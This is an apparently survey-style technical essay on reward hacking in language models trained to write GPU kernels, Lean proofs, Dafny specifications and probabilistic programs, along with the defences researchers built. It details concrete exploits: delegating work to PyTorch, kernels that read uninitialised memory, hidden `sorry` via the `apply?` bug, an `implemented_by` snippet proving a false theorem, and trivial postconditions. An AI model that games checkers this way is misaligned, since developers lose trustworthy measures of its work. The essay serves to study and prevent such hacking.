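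The model should write Stan directly, and the full SafeStan compiler should reject any program it cannot verify. Three coin flips would be a good first task, because M is then a sum of only eight likelihoods. If the evaluator computed each likelihood by accurate numerical integration instead of random simulation, the audit could cover every program and use a much smaller tolerance than 0.05. Zero failures among 3,000 independent accepted programs would suggest a failure rate below about 0.1%. Programs within a run are related, so the main comparison should be between whole runs.

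A few runs would be enough if the effect were large. If the gate had no effect, three runs of each kind would show hacking in all the ungated runs and none of the gated ones by chance 5% of the time. With five of each, this would happen 0.4% of the time. The experimenters should also compare the accuracy of the honest programs in the two sets of runs, since a gate could prevent hacking by preventing the model from writing anything useful.

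A more demanding test would reward a model directly for finding accepted programs with the wrong total mass. The reward could be the distance of log M from zero for accepted programs and zero for rejected ones. Honest modelling would then receive no reward, so training would only push the model to break the checker. The search could start with Stan features that the core proof does not cover, such as parameters with declared bounds. A single accepted program with the wrong total mass would disprove the guarantee and show the developers which rule or piece of code to fix.

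## Rules about form without a guarantee about meaning: GPU kernels

SafeStan's rules restrict the form of a program, and for the core language, a proof shows that programs following such rules have a total mass of 1. Other checks on AI-written code also examine form, but they only ban known tricks, and nobody has proved that a program without those tricks does what it should. Several groups have trained language models to write GPU kernels and reported what got past their checks, and these reports are evidence of how well such bans work.

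### The task and its easiest hack

A GPU kernel is a function that thousands of threads on a graphics processor run at the same time. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, has ready-made kernels for common operations. A program that multiplies two matrices, adds a bias and sets negative numbers to zero may run three of these kernels, each writing its result to main memory for the next to read. A custom kernel can fuse the three steps and avoid most of these writes and reads. Programmers write custom kernels in CUDA for Nvidia chips, in HIP for AMD chips, or in Triton, a higher-level language based on Python.

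KernelBench, a benchmark for this task, contains 250 PyTorch programs: 100 single operations (Level 1), 100 short sequences of operations (Level 2) and 50 complete neural networks (Level 3). A language model receives one of these programs and tries to write a faster replacement. The evaluator runs both programs on a few random inputs, checks that the outputs agree within a tolerance, and measures the speed-up, which is the original's running time divided by the replacement's.

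The easiest hack is to let PyTorch do the work. Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TritonRL*, give an example, simplified here:

```python
@triton.jit
def copy_kernel(...):      # copies its input to its output
    ...

def forward(self, x, y):
    z = x @ y              # PyTorch multiplies the matrices
    return triton_copy(z)  # runs copy_kernel on the result
```

The line `@triton.jit` marks a Triton kernel, so this looks like a Triton program. Its output is correct because PyTorch computed it. Its speed-up over PyTorch is about 1 at best, but the real kernels a small model writes are often wrong or slower than PyTorch. The hack can therefore still earn one of the highest rewards in its group.

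Programs can delegate the work more or less openly. All four programs in this table give the right output.

| Program | Contains a custom kernel | Runs it | Kernel does the main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls `torch.matmul` and nothing else | no | no | no |
| Defines a kernel but never calls it | yes | no | no |
| Multiplies with PyTorch, then copies with a kernel | yes | yes | no |
| Multiplies inside the kernel | yes | yes | yes |

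Whether leaving work to PyTorch counts as cheating depends on what the designer wants. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *Toward Better HIP Kernel Generation for AMD GPUs* describes a 14-billion-parameter model that left a compute-heavy convolution in PyTorch and fused only the lighter steps after it. The lab considers this good judgement, since PyTorch's convolution is hard to beat. Woo and colleagues' rules invalidated a similar program, which left the convolution to PyTorch and added the bias in Triton. A designer who wants fast software should allow such programs, but one who wants to teach a model to write kernels may have reason to ban them.

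### Lists of forbidden code

The simplest rule requires the program to contain a Triton kernel. AutoTriton, an earlier model with 8 billion parameters, received no reward during training for code without `@triton.jit`. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 10% of AutoTriton's Level 1 programs were still hacks, including some that defined a kernel but never called it.

KernelBench's developers proposed a longer list of rules in December 2025 and adopted it the following month. Their static checker searches a program's text for patterns that suggest cheating:

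- PyTorch's ready-made layers, such as `nn.Linear` and `nn.Conv2d`
- high-level operations such as `torch.softmax`
- a `try` block that falls back on PyTorch if the custom kernel fails
- a switch to lower numerical precision
- the absence of any code in the required kernel language

Users can treat each group of patterns as an error or as a warning, depending on how much PyTorch they want to allow. *Static Kernel Code Checker* (simonguozirui, 2025) warns that the list is "by no means complete" and does not replace checks at run time. A reviewer suggested analysing the program's syntax tree instead of its text and making the forbidden PyTorch functions raise an error when called. Either change would make the bans harder to evade, but a program that obeyed them could still compute the wrong answer.

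Rules of this kind are still in use. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a syntax-tree check that requires a CUDA kernel and rejects programs that delegate every operation. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) describes hacking as "prevented by construction" and discusses calls to library attention functions and precompiled vendor kernels. Banning those calls stops a model from using them but doesn't guarantee that the remaining kernels are correct.

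### Training with a linter and a judge

Woo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to write Triton. They first trained it to imitate about 60,000 examples from a larger model, either DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-OSS 120B, and then trained it with GRPO. To earn a reward, a program had to match the PyTorch output on five random inputs and pass two checks for cheating. A rule-based linter confirmed that the program called a Triton kernel and flagged the use of PyTorch modules. A language-model judge with 235 billion parameters checked for delegation, hard-coded results and missing steps.

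The table gives the percentage of tasks on which at least one of ten attempts was correct. "Unchecked" means the evaluation did not check whether the Triton kernel did the computation.

| Model | Level 1, checked | Level 1, unchecked | Level 2, checked | Level 2, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no kernel training | 23 | 25 | 0 | 56 |
| AutoTriton | 57 | 87 | 1 | 94 |
| After imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 54 | 60 | 13 | 67 |
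| The same, after GRPO | 78 | 81 | 23 | 77 |
| After imitating GPT-OSS 120B | 64 | 73 | 13 | 25 |
| The same, after GRPO | 76 | 78 | 23 | 30 |

AutoTriton appears to solve 94% of Level 2 tasks, but only 1% if delegation does not count. Woo and colleagues emphasise that the gap between these two scores is at most three points for their own models on Level 1, and they take this as evidence that the models learned to write real kernels. But on Level 2, the model that imitated DeepSeek-R1 had a gap of 54 points both before and after GRPO. The model that imitated GPT-OSS had a gap of 12 points before GRPO and 7 after. So on Level 2, the choice of examples to imitate seems to have mattered more than the checks during reinforcement learning. One successful hack in ten attempts is enough to widen the gap, so hacks could have become rarer without changing these figures much.

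Comparing two methods that start from the same model, Seed-Coder-8B, gives the checks more support. Seed-Coder-8B produced at least one valid kernel on 49% of Level 2 tasks. Training lowered this to 11% for AutoTriton and raised it to 86% for Woo and colleagues' method. But the methods also differ in their examples, rewards and training inputs. Woo and colleagues report no run of their method without the checks, and each of their results comes from a single training run.

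Measured against a stronger language model, Claude Opus 4.5, the judge and linter together had false positive and false negative rates of 2% each on 4,000 Level 1 kernels. Even a low error rate can matter on hard tasks, where honest successes are rare. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 programs are honest successes and 600 pass the output test by delegating. If the checks miss 2% of the hacks, 12 of the 52 rewarded programs are hacks, or nearly a quarter. Woo and colleagues trained mainly on Level 1 tasks, where honest successes are more common. When they scored the finished models with Opus 4.5 as the judge, correctness on Level 1 changed by at most three points, so the models had probably not learned to exploit quirks of the training judge.

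### Checking that the kernel runs

Liu and colleagues modified the code that launches Triton kernels to record every launch at run time, and marked a program as incorrect if it launched none. This catches an unused kernel without a judge. They also measured each program in both PyTorch's training and evaluation modes, because one hack appeared very fast by skipping the real computation in training mode, the default.

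The researchers trained 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, which could revise each kernel twice after seeing the results. They also trained a matched version of the 8-billion-parameter model without the launch check, then applied the check when evaluating both versions. The version trained without the check stopped improving after about 50 steps, while the other kept improving, producing more kernels that were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch. This is better evidence that a check helps training than a comparison between separately developed models, though it appears to rest on one run of each version.

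During training with the check, the 14-billion-parameter model's hacking rate on Level 2 fell from about 20% to about 3%. Its final rate on Level 1 was 1.7%. Liu and colleagues do not report how the rate would have changed without the check. They also appear to have used the same check to measure hacking, so these figures would leave out any hacks it missed.

The model then satisfied the check without doing much useful work, which Liu and colleagues call "lazy optimization". In one program, it wrote a real kernel for a small summation that took up 0.014% of the GPU time and left everything else to PyTorch. The share of programs at least as fast as PyTorch kept rising, but the share at least 1.2 times as fast levelled off after about 100 steps.

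They responded by adding the custom kernels' share of the total GPU time to the reward. This could seem to reward slow kernels, since a slower kernel takes a larger share. Let R be the original program's running time, a the time spent on operations left to PyTorch, and t the time spent in custom kernels. The speed-up and the share then add up to

R/(a + t) + t/(a + t) = (R + t)/(a + t).

If a is less than R, the reward falls as t grows, so a slower kernel earns less. However, Liu and colleagues cap the speed-up term at 3, and when two kernels both reach the cap, the slower one earns more. With R = 10 milliseconds and a = 1 millisecond, a kernel that takes 1 millisecond earns 3 + 0.50, and one that takes 2 milliseconds earns 3 + 0.67. This probably made little difference, because they note that speed-ups above 3 are uncommon.

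With this reward, and a filter that discarded most low-share programs, 20% of the 8-billion-parameter model's Level 2 programs were at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch, up from 5.6% before reinforcement learning. Only 0.8% reached that speed-up over `torch.compile`, PyTorch's optimising compiler, which is a stronger baseline than ordinary PyTorch. A designer who would otherwise use the compiler therefore gains very little from these kernels, even though nearly all of them pass the launch check.

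### A 104-fold speed-up from a real kernel

Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a kernel that a rule about form would accept but that computed wrong results. The start-up's agent had to speed up a program that multiplies matrices, applies dropout (which randomly zeroes values during training) and then applies softmax (which turns each row into probabilities). The agent wrote a single HIP kernel with code for all three steps and no calls to PyTorch's versions. The measured speed-up was 104.89×.

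The kernel requested 65,792 bytes of shared memory, the small fast memory that a group of threads shares, but the AMD chip allows only 65,536. The software that launches kernels should have blocked the launch, but the version in use ran it anyway, and the kernel read and wrote uninitialised memory. It finished in 0.020 milliseconds. The matrix multiplication alone needs about 34 billion multiplications, and doing them all in that time would require 1.7 million billion per second, well beyond the chip's peak.

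The output test missed this because its tolerance was too loose. Each row had 16,384 probabilities that added up to 1, so a typical value was about 0.00006, and the test allowed errors of 0.001. A kernel that returned only zeros would have passed too, as long as no correct probability was much above 0.001.

A search for forbidden calls finds nothing wrong with this program, and a judge looking for missing steps would probably accept it. The agent may have miscounted the memory. But in training, the kernel would have earned the maximum reward whether or not the agent intended to cheat.

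Wafer's new defence runs each kernel several times on the same input and rejects it if any bit of the output changes. This catches kernels that read leftover memory, but a kernel that always returned zeros would still pass. The rule would also reject some correct kernels. For example, in one of Woo and colleagues' kernels for mean squared error, groups of threads add their partial sums in whatever order they finish, so rounding can change the last digits between runs.

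Other hacks interfere with the timing. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports that agents hid work from its timers or exploited the repeated timing runs. It clears the GPU's cache between runs, monitors the number of threads and uses a language model to inspect each submission. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) uses hidden tests and a faster PyTorch baseline, then has two language models examine the 453 kernels that still show a speed-up. Each measure fixes a known weakness, but none proves that an accepted kernel is correct on every input.

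### Rewrites that preserve the result

A scheduling language avoids this problem by separating what a program computes from how the computer runs it. A person writes a short, simple definition of the result. The optimiser, whether a person or a language model, can only choose a schedule, which sets the order of the work, where to store data and which threads do each part. Halide, a language for image processing, popularised this separation. Exo, a more recent language, lets the user transform a simple program with rewrite rules, each of which checks that the new program computes the same thing as the old one.

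Matrix multiplication shows how this works. For two matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, the definition is:

```python
for i in range(1024):
    for j in range(1024):
        for k in range(1024):
            C[i,j] += A[i,k] * B[k,j]
```

If every value comes from main memory, this program reads about 2.1 billion values from A and B. A common rewrite, tiling, splits each loop into 32 blocks of 32 steps and works on one block at a time. The GPU copies two 32-by-32 blocks into fast memory and uses each value 32 times before copying the next two. This reduces the reads from main memory to 67 million values.

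Tiling is safe because the new program performs the same multiplications, each exactly once. If the blocks run in the right order, the products are also added to each entry of C in the original order, so the rounding is the same. The rule has to check that the blocks cover the loop exactly. Splitting a loop of 1,000 steps into 32 blocks of 32 would give 1,024 steps, so the rule must either reject the split or add code that skips the extra 24.

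Running the program on many threads can also cause errors, because if two threads add to the same entry of C at once, one may overwrite the other's result. *Exo-GPU* (2026) extends Exo to handle this in two stages. Exo's 60-plus existing rules first show that the rewritten program is equivalent to the original when its steps run one after another. The extension then checks that the parallel version gives the same result as the sequential one. The developers used these tools to turn a simple matrix multiplication into a kernel for Nvidia's Hopper chips that reached over 80% of the theoretical peak speed on large matrices and sometimes beat Nvidia's own library.

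If a language model could submit only a list of such rewrites, it could not secretly call a library, skip a step or change the timer. A poor choice would make the kernel slow but not wrong, so the model could optimise only speed. This meets the first of the four premises, provided the rewrite rules are sound. The trusted base still includes the code that generates the final kernel and the software that launches it. A schedule could request too much shared memory, as Wafer's kernel did, unless the compiler checked the limit.

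### Which optimisations are lost

A scheduling language can express tiling, loop reordering, keeping data in fast memory and dividing work among threads. Loop rewrites alone do not lead to a different algorithm, such as Strassen's method, which divides each of two matrices into four blocks and multiplies the matrices with seven block multiplications instead of eight. That reduction comes from an algebraic identity, not from reordering the same operations.

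A scheduling language may also rule out shortcuts for special cases. One of Woo and colleagues' models achieved an 11-fold speed-up on a task that multiplies a diagonal matrix by an ordinary one. PyTorch's version treats the diagonal matrix like any other, although nearly all its entries are zero. For N rows and M columns, this takes N²M multiplications. The model's kernel multiplied each row of the ordinary matrix by the matching diagonal entry, which takes only NM. The designer wants improvements like this, but a model limited to a scheduling language could find this one only if the language had a rule for removing multiplications by known zeros.

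Lower precision is a different kind of loss because it changes the result. Storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 halves the memory traffic, and modern GPUs multiply them much faster. An ordinary output test may accept the small errors, but a rewrite rule that preserves the result exactly cannot introduce them. The designer can put 16-bit numbers in the definition, so that a person decides how much accuracy to give up. Strassen's method could be added as a rewrite rule, but someone would have to prove it correct, as Stan's developers would have to do for each new primitive.

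### Language models that choose rewrites

*Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (2025) prompts a language model to assist a compiler. The model receives a set of nested loops and details of the processor, analyses the loops and suggests transformations. After the compiler responds, the model can add, change or withdraw suggestions.

*Interactive Compiler Scheduling by Navigation* (2026) goes further. Its system, Voya, offers the model only steps that can lead to a valid schedule, so the model never has to learn which steps the compiler would reject, and every schedule it reaches has the compiler's correctness guarantees. The paper also describes work by Costa and colleagues, who had language models translate Triton kernels directly into PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia chips. The models beat the Triton compiler with optimisations it could not express, but most of the advantage disappeared when Costa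 and colleagues restricted the models to code that their verifier supported.

It is unclear how much of the speed that free-form kernels gain in training would remain under this restriction. One could train two copies of the same model on the same tasks, one to write Triton with a launch check and the other to choose rewrites, and compare the speed of the kernels that an independent audit finds correct.

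*LARK* (2026) lets a language model write any kernel but requires a proof that it is correct. The task fixes the theorem to be proved before anyone sees the kernel. An agent must then prove in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, that the kernel matches the PyTorch program in exact arithmetic, always finishes, and has no memory faults or conflicts between threads. LARK rejects any kernel without such a proof, so an agent's mistake can get a correct kernel rejected but cannot get an incorrect one accepted, as long as Lean and the formal model of the GPU are correct.

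## Machine-checked proofs as rewards: faulty checkers and weak specifications

LARK accepts a GPU kernel only with a Lean proof that it is correct. Developers also train language models to write proofs, with a reward of 1 when the checker accepts a proof and 0 otherwise. An accepted proof is the strongest guarantee a restricted language can offer, because it establishes its theorem for every possible case. Models have still earned rewards without doing the intended work, through faults in the software around the checker and through theorem statements too weak to require that work.

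### What Lean and Dafny check

In Lean, every statement is a type, and a proof of it is a term of that type. People rarely write the term directly. They write tactics, which are commands that build it step by step. A small program called the kernel (unrelated to GPU kernels) then checks that the finished term has the right type. A faulty tactic may build a wrong term, but the kernel will reject it. Dafny is a programming language in which each method can have a specification. A `requires` clause, or precondition, limits the inputs, and an `ensures` clause, or postcondition, sets conditions that the result must meet. Dafny turns the program and its specification into logical formulas, which an automatic solver tries to prove. Loops also need invariants, which are statements that stay true on every pass. The solver sometimes fails on a correct program, but it should never accept an incorrect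 one.

### An unfinished proof that passed

In Lean, the placeholder `sorry` can stand in for a missing part of a proof. The file still compiles, so an evaluator has to check for the placeholder, as *SorryDB* (2026) points out. Lean normally warns when a theorem uses `sorry`, but *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in versions before 4.20.0 that let some unfinished proofs pass without this warning.

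The bug involved `apply?`, a tactic that searches Lean's library for results that might help. Authors use it while they work and then replace it with one of its suggestions. If it stays in a finished proof, it acts as a hidden `sorry`. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, left it in a proof for a problem from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students. The problem is to show that a × b ≤ n, where a and b are the dimensions of a block of ones inside a certain kind of n-by-n matrix. The core of the proof, slightly simplified, is:

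```lean
calc a * b = Cardinal.toNat (a * b) := by simp
  _ ≤ Cardinal.toNat n := by apply?
  _ = n := by simp
```

The first and last lines convert between ordinary whole numbers and cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets. The middle line restates the whole problem and calls `apply?` to solve it. Lean sorts cardinal numbers into levels called universes, and a mismatch between levels in this proof made Lean abandon the theorem before sending it to the kernel or printing the warning. Lean reported no error, so the proof counted as a success.

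The kernel never received the theorem, so it did not accept a false proof. The fault was in the evaluation, which treated the absence of reported errors as success, much as the Python evaluator counted exit code 0 as a pass.

The model's developers presented what was probably the same behaviour as a new skill. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) reported that the 7-billion-parameter model solved 13 Putnam problems that the 671-billion-parameter version had missed, raising their combined total from 49 to 62 of 658. They noticed that the smaller model often used `Cardinal.toNat` and `Cardinal.natCast_inj`, which were absent from the larger model's proofs, and concluded that this technique helped with problems about finite sizes. Both of the faulty Putnam proofs that Ammanamanchi and colleagues print use one of these functions, and the cardinal numbers trigger the bug. *LeanTree*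 (2025) had already suggested that the smaller model might have learned to exploit `apply?`.

It is unclear how many of the 13 solutions are invalid. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three affected proofs, two of them for Putnam problems. Training could easily have reinforced the trick, because Ren and colleagues rewarded every proof that Lean accepted and, in an earlier stage, added accepted proofs to the examples the model imitated. But none of these papers reports how often the trick appeared before and after training.

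Bodla and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, found more such proofs when they ran the 7-billion-parameter model on Putnam problems and checked what each accepted proof depended on. With 32 attempts per problem, 4 apparent successes depended on a hidden `sorry`, and with 128 attempts, 8 did. A tree search that used Lean's verdicts to decide where to try next produced 11 and 19, respectively. Bodla and Yang do not attribute the higher counts to the search, but their results show that a faulty verdict can misdirect a search as well as a training run.

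### Trusting the compiler

A language designer can also enlarge the trusted base to allow proofs that need a lot of computation. Suppose someone wants to prove that a large number is prime. They can write a function that tests for primes, prove once that it returns `true` only for primes, and then run it on the number. *Composing SAT and Algebraic Certificates in Lean for End-to-End Circuit Verification* (2026) describes two tactics for the last step. With `decide`, the kernel evaluates the function itself, which adds nothing to the trusted base but suits only small computations. With `native_decide`, Lean runs the function as compiled code and records the result as an axiom, a statement that the kernel accepts without proof.

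The guarantee then depends on much more software than the kernel. *count-catcher* (2026) lists the compiler, the runtime system, the library for large numbers, and fast substitutes for library functions that nobody has proved equivalent to the originals. Authors can add substitutes of their own with the attribute `implemented_by`, which makes a false proof easy:

```lean
def yes (n : Nat) : Bool := true
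@[implemented_by yes] def no (n : Nat) : Bool := false
theorem wrong : no 0 = true := by native_decide
```

`no` always returns `false` by definition, and the kernel can prove that. The compiled program runs `yes` instead, so `native_decide` "proves" that `no 0` is `true`. Lean can derive any statement from these two contradictory results.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that compiler bugs and substitutes have both already produced proofs of `False`, whereas *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026) treats a compiler bug that would invalidate its proofs as hypothetical. Carelessness can also produce a proof of `False`. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) describes a small test in which Lean used a compiled library left over from an earlier version of a checker. The old code gave a different answer from the new definition, and Lean accepted a proof of `False`.

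### Audits, bans and what they cost

The main defence is an axiom audit. The Lean command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three. A gap left by `sorry` adds the axiom `sorryAx`, and results from `native_decide` also appear in the list. For example, the audit of the main theorem in *Exact rational certificates and a Lean formalization of the eleven-variable Vasc inequality* (2026) lists the three standard axioms and 1,215 more from compiled computations. The audit shows which assumptions a proof depends on, but not whether the compiled results are right, so an evaluator needs a rule about which axioms to allow.

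Lean's developers and users have built such a rule into comparator, a tool that accepts only a conservative set of axioms and forbids `native_decide`. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend strict checks like these for training rewards. They caution that comparator misses some faults, such as the `apply?` bug, and also advise using a corrected version of Lean.

Many projects ban particular tactics by name. LeanTree forbids `apply?` unless the user enables it. *CAM-Bench* (2026) instructs models not to use `sorry`, `axiom`, `apply?` and about ten other constructs. Models may not follow a prompt instruction, so the evaluator still has to check for these constructs. Even an enforced list covers only known tricks, as do the lists of forbidden PyTorch calls for GPU kernels.

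Banning `native_decide` excludes some honest proofs. In *From Rules to Nash Equilibria*, 145 of 2,627 theorems use it because the kernel fails on the same computations or runs out of time. The paper describes moving them to the kernel as possible but demanding. *PBLean* (2026), which converts certificates from automatic solvers into Lean theorems, can also build proofs that the kernel checks in full, but only for small problems.

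Researchers can sometimes reorganise a large computation so that the kernel can manage it. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) splits its calculation into 3,204 pieces and has the kernel check each one. The matrix multiplication result also has a proof that relies on the kernel alone. These research projects could run long computations, but a training loop has to check thousands of proofs quickly, so a ban would probably rule out many theorems of this kind. The ban would, however, stop the model from gaining anything from errors in the compiler.

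### Errors in estimated likelihoods

Marginal likelihoods have the same weakness because evaluators usually estimate them, so evaluator hacking remains possible even when a program is normalised. The following examples are calculations, not exploits observed in training.

Random error alone is fairly harmless. Many simulation methods produce an estimate Ẑ that is never negative and whose average is the true likelihood Z. By Markov's inequality, the chance of overestimating the log-likelihood by at least a nats is then

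P(log Ẑ ≥ log Z + a) ≤ e⁻ᵃ.

An error of 7 nats in the program's favour has at most a 1 in 1,100 chance of occurring. The average of log Ẑ also never exceeds log Z, for the same reason that dequantisation gives a lower bound. Making the estimate noisier therefore cannot raise a program's expected reward above the true value.

This protection disappears if the trainer leaves out failed estimates. Suppose two programs model twelve flips of a fair coin. The first observes each flip under a fair coin. The second samples a guess for each flip, then observes the flip under a coin certain to match the guess. When the second program's likelihood is averaged over its guesses, both programs give each sequence a likelihood of 1/4,096, so both are normalised and describe the same distribution. Suppose the evaluator estimates that average from 500 sets of guesses.

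| | Fair-coin program | Guessing program |
|---|---|---|
| Exact log-likelihood | −8.32 | −8.32 |
| Chance of an estimate above zero | 100% | 11.5% |
| Usual score when the estimate is above zero | −8.32 | −6.21 |

Usually none of the 500 guesses matches all twelve flips, so the estimate is zero. When one matches, the estimate is 1/500, about eight times too high. If the trainer treats zeros as failed runs and leaves them out of the update, only the overestimates remain, and the guessing program appears 2.1 nats better. Giving zeros a very low reward would remove this advantage.

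An evaluator that replaces an integral with a sum over a grid allows a more reliable exploit. Suppose the grid contains slopes spaced 0.1 apart, including 2.0. A Stan program that contains `beta ~ normal(2, 0.001)` follows SafeStan's rules, and its prior has a peak density of about 399. The sum multiplies this peak by the spacing of 0.1, so the prior appears to have a mass of 39.9 instead of 1. This inflates the program's log-likelihood by 3.7 nats, and a narrower prior would inflate it more. The error cancels when the reward subtracts one such log-likelihood from another, as it did in the Stan regression experiment. Otherwise the evaluator needs a finer grid wherever the density is concentrated.

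Overflow can turn a good score into an infinite one. The largest finite double-precision number is about e⁷⁰⁹. For a hundred measurements with a standard deviation of 0.0001, an accurate model has a log-likelihood of about 779, so an evaluator that converts it to an ordinary likelihood before averaging gets infinity. Every model above the limit then receives the same score. The standard remedy is to subtract the largest log-likelihood before converting and add it back afterwards.

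### Postconditions that a constant satisfies

Even a flawless proof checker can reward a useless program, because it only checks the program against the specification. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to write Dafny programs for 618 tasks, most of which came with a specification and an empty method to fill in. The reward was 1 for a program that passed verification, 0.1 for one that only compiled, and 0 for one that changed the specification or switched off verification. The average reward on separate test tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

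One of the tasks was a contest problem about packing cowbells into boxes. The model's solution was:

```dafny
method solve(n: int, k: int, L: seq<int>)  // the inputs
  returns (result: int)                    // the answer
  requires ValidInput(n, k, L)             // precondition
  ensures result >= 0                      // postcondition
{
  result := 0;                             // the model's program
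}
```

The postcondition requires only that the answer is not negative, so Dafny correctly accepts a program that always returns 0. A faithful postcondition would require that boxes of the returned size are large enough and that any smaller size is too small.

Other specifications contained the solution. One included a function, `RemainingFarmArea`, that computed the required area, and the model's program called it. This is less serious because the program returns the right answer. As with GPU programs that leave the computation to PyTorch, it is a problem only if the designer wants the model to learn to solve such tasks itself.

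Tan found these cases by inspecting five test tasks at regular intervals during training, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from weak specifications. Tan then used a language model to select 1,149 of 2,334 tasks, keeping those with faithful specifications that revealed little of the solution and were not too easy. With these tasks, the reward on test tasks peaked at 0.247 and fell to 0.097 by the end of training. The lower figures do not measure the earlier cheating, because the new tasks were also harder and used a different output format. In a later set-up, where the model could revise a program after seeing Dafny's error messages, the share of test tasks with a verified program rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

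### Models that write their own specifications

The problem is worse when the model writes the specification. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) gave models finished Dafny programs and trained them to add specifications. When the reward depended only on whether the result compiled and passed verification, the models left out clauses that were hard to prove and wrote trivial ones instead. The verification rate rose while specification quality fell. The extreme case is `ensures true`, which holds for every program and so places no constraint on what the program does.

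Yan and colleagues responded with a subset reward, which compares the model's specification with a reference. Write R for the reference and G for the generated specification. The program must pass verification, and Dafny must also prove two implications:

1. R_pre ⇒ G_pre
2. R_pre ⇒ (G_post ⇒ R_post)

The first holds if the generated specification allows every input that the reference allows. The second holds if, for those inputs, the generated specification guarantees at least as much about the result. Suppose a method returns the absolute value y of a number x, and the reference allows every x and guarantees y ≥ 0. The table shows whether each condition holds for four generated specifications.

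| Generated specification | Outcome |
|---|---|
| `ensures true` | Fails the second condition, since `true` does not imply y ≥ 0 |
| `requires x > 0`, `ensures y == x` | Fails the first condition, since it excludes some allowed inputs |
| `ensures false` | Satisfies both conditions but fails verification |
| `ensures y >= 0 && (y == x \|\| y == -x)` | Earns the reward |

The third row shows why the reward still needs ordinary verification. A false postcondition implies everything, so the comparison alone would reward it.

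With the subset reward, the verification rate was slightly lower, but the specifications were much better. On 300 programs that combined several functions, a 14-billion-parameter model's specifications passed verification in 14.0% of attempts after training with this reward, compared with 8.3% before reinforcement learning. The models also sometimes wrote meaningful postconditions that did not appear in the training data.

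The reward still depends on the reference specifications, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for most of the training data. Once a specification is at least as strong as its reference, strengthening it further earns no more reward. In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the reference with tests. They ran each program on various inputs, changed the outputs to wrong ones, and measured how many of the wrong outputs a specification ruled out. Compilation and verification together earn a reward of up to 0.5, and a specification that passes both earns up to 0.5 more, in proportion to the wrong outputs it rejects.

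One of their examples is a method that searches a list for an item with a given name and returns `found`. There are eight wrong results to reject. The last two columns, calculated from the two rewards' definitions, show how each reward would treat the specifications.

| Postcondition | Wrong results rejected | Subset condition | Test reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| If `found` is true, some item matches (the reference) | 2 of 8 | met | 0.125 |
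| Also, if the first item matches, `found` is true | 5 of 8 | met | 0.3125 |
| `found` is true exactly when some item matches | 8 of 8 | met | 0.5 |

Huang and colleagues compared the two rewards on 232 programs, using 7-billion-parameter models that started from the same checkpoint. Before reinforcement learning, the specifications rejected 18.2% of wrong outputs. Training with the test reward raised this to 24.3%, while training with a reward like Re:Form's lowered it slightly to 17.6%. With the test reward, only 10.4% of attempts passed verification.

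In another experiment, with a smaller model, Huang and colleagues removed the reward for verification. The model's specifications then rejected more wrong outputs (29.4%, up from 22.2%), but fewer passed verification than before training. A specification can reject every wrong output by rejecting the correct ones too. One that has passed verification allows everything the program does, so it rejects only outputs the program cannot produce.

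Tests of this kind compare a specification with the program, not with what the programmer intended. If a method that should return the largest number in a list returned the smallest, the best possible specification would say that it returns the smallest. The reward used by Huang and colleagues is useful for describing code that already works, but, as they acknowledge, it cannot reveal that the code does the wrong thing.

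### Keeping the specification fixed

Another approach is to prevent the model from changing the specification. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) does this and also gives partial credit for unfinished proofs. The system extracts the specification from each submitted program and requires it to match the original exactly. It also looks for statements that make the verifier assume something instead of proving it.

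Partial credit comes from proof obligations, the separate facts that the verifier has to establish. The system counts these before the model starts, so a model cannot improve its score by adding easy ones, such as the loop invariant `true`. Suppose a task has three postconditions, with a weight of 1 for the category, and two safety checks, with a weight of 0.5. A program that fails one postcondition and passes both safety checks scores

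(1 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5 ≈ 0.78.

A complete proof adds 2 to the score. Changing the specification subtracts 1 and forfeits this bonus, and an unproved assumption subtracts 3. A partial proof that avoids both penalties therefore always scores at least as well as one that incurs either.

Ma and colleagues trained a model with 35 billion parameters to write both programs and proofs. On DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs, the share of test tasks with a complete proof rose from 66.1% to 93.5%, compared with only 71.0% after training with a plain pass-or-fail reward. They chose the best version of each model using these same test tasks, which probably makes all the trained models look slightly better than they are.

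In a harder experiment, the model had to fix real faults in Python projects and also write and prove a separate program that modelled the required behaviour. In the best results after training, 88.1% of these programs passed full verification, but only 72.5% of the fixes passed the projects' hidden tests. The proof covered only the separate program, so it could be valid even when the fix was wrong.

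### The cost of a good specification

Fixing the specification stops the model from weakening it but does not make it strong. Tan's evaluator already rejected any change to the specification, but the cowbell program still passed because the specification was weak from the start. The defence works only if someone writes a specification that captures the task.

Writing formal specifications takes a lot of skilled work. Yan and colleagues cite an estimate of about 220 hours for two computer scientists to specify 50 beginner-level programs, or more than four hours per program. At that rate, specifying the 919 training tasks in Tan's filtered collection would take about 4,000 hours. Research mathematics can be much slower. Tan notes that a team of experts needed a month to translate the statement of one key theorem into Lean before they could prove it.

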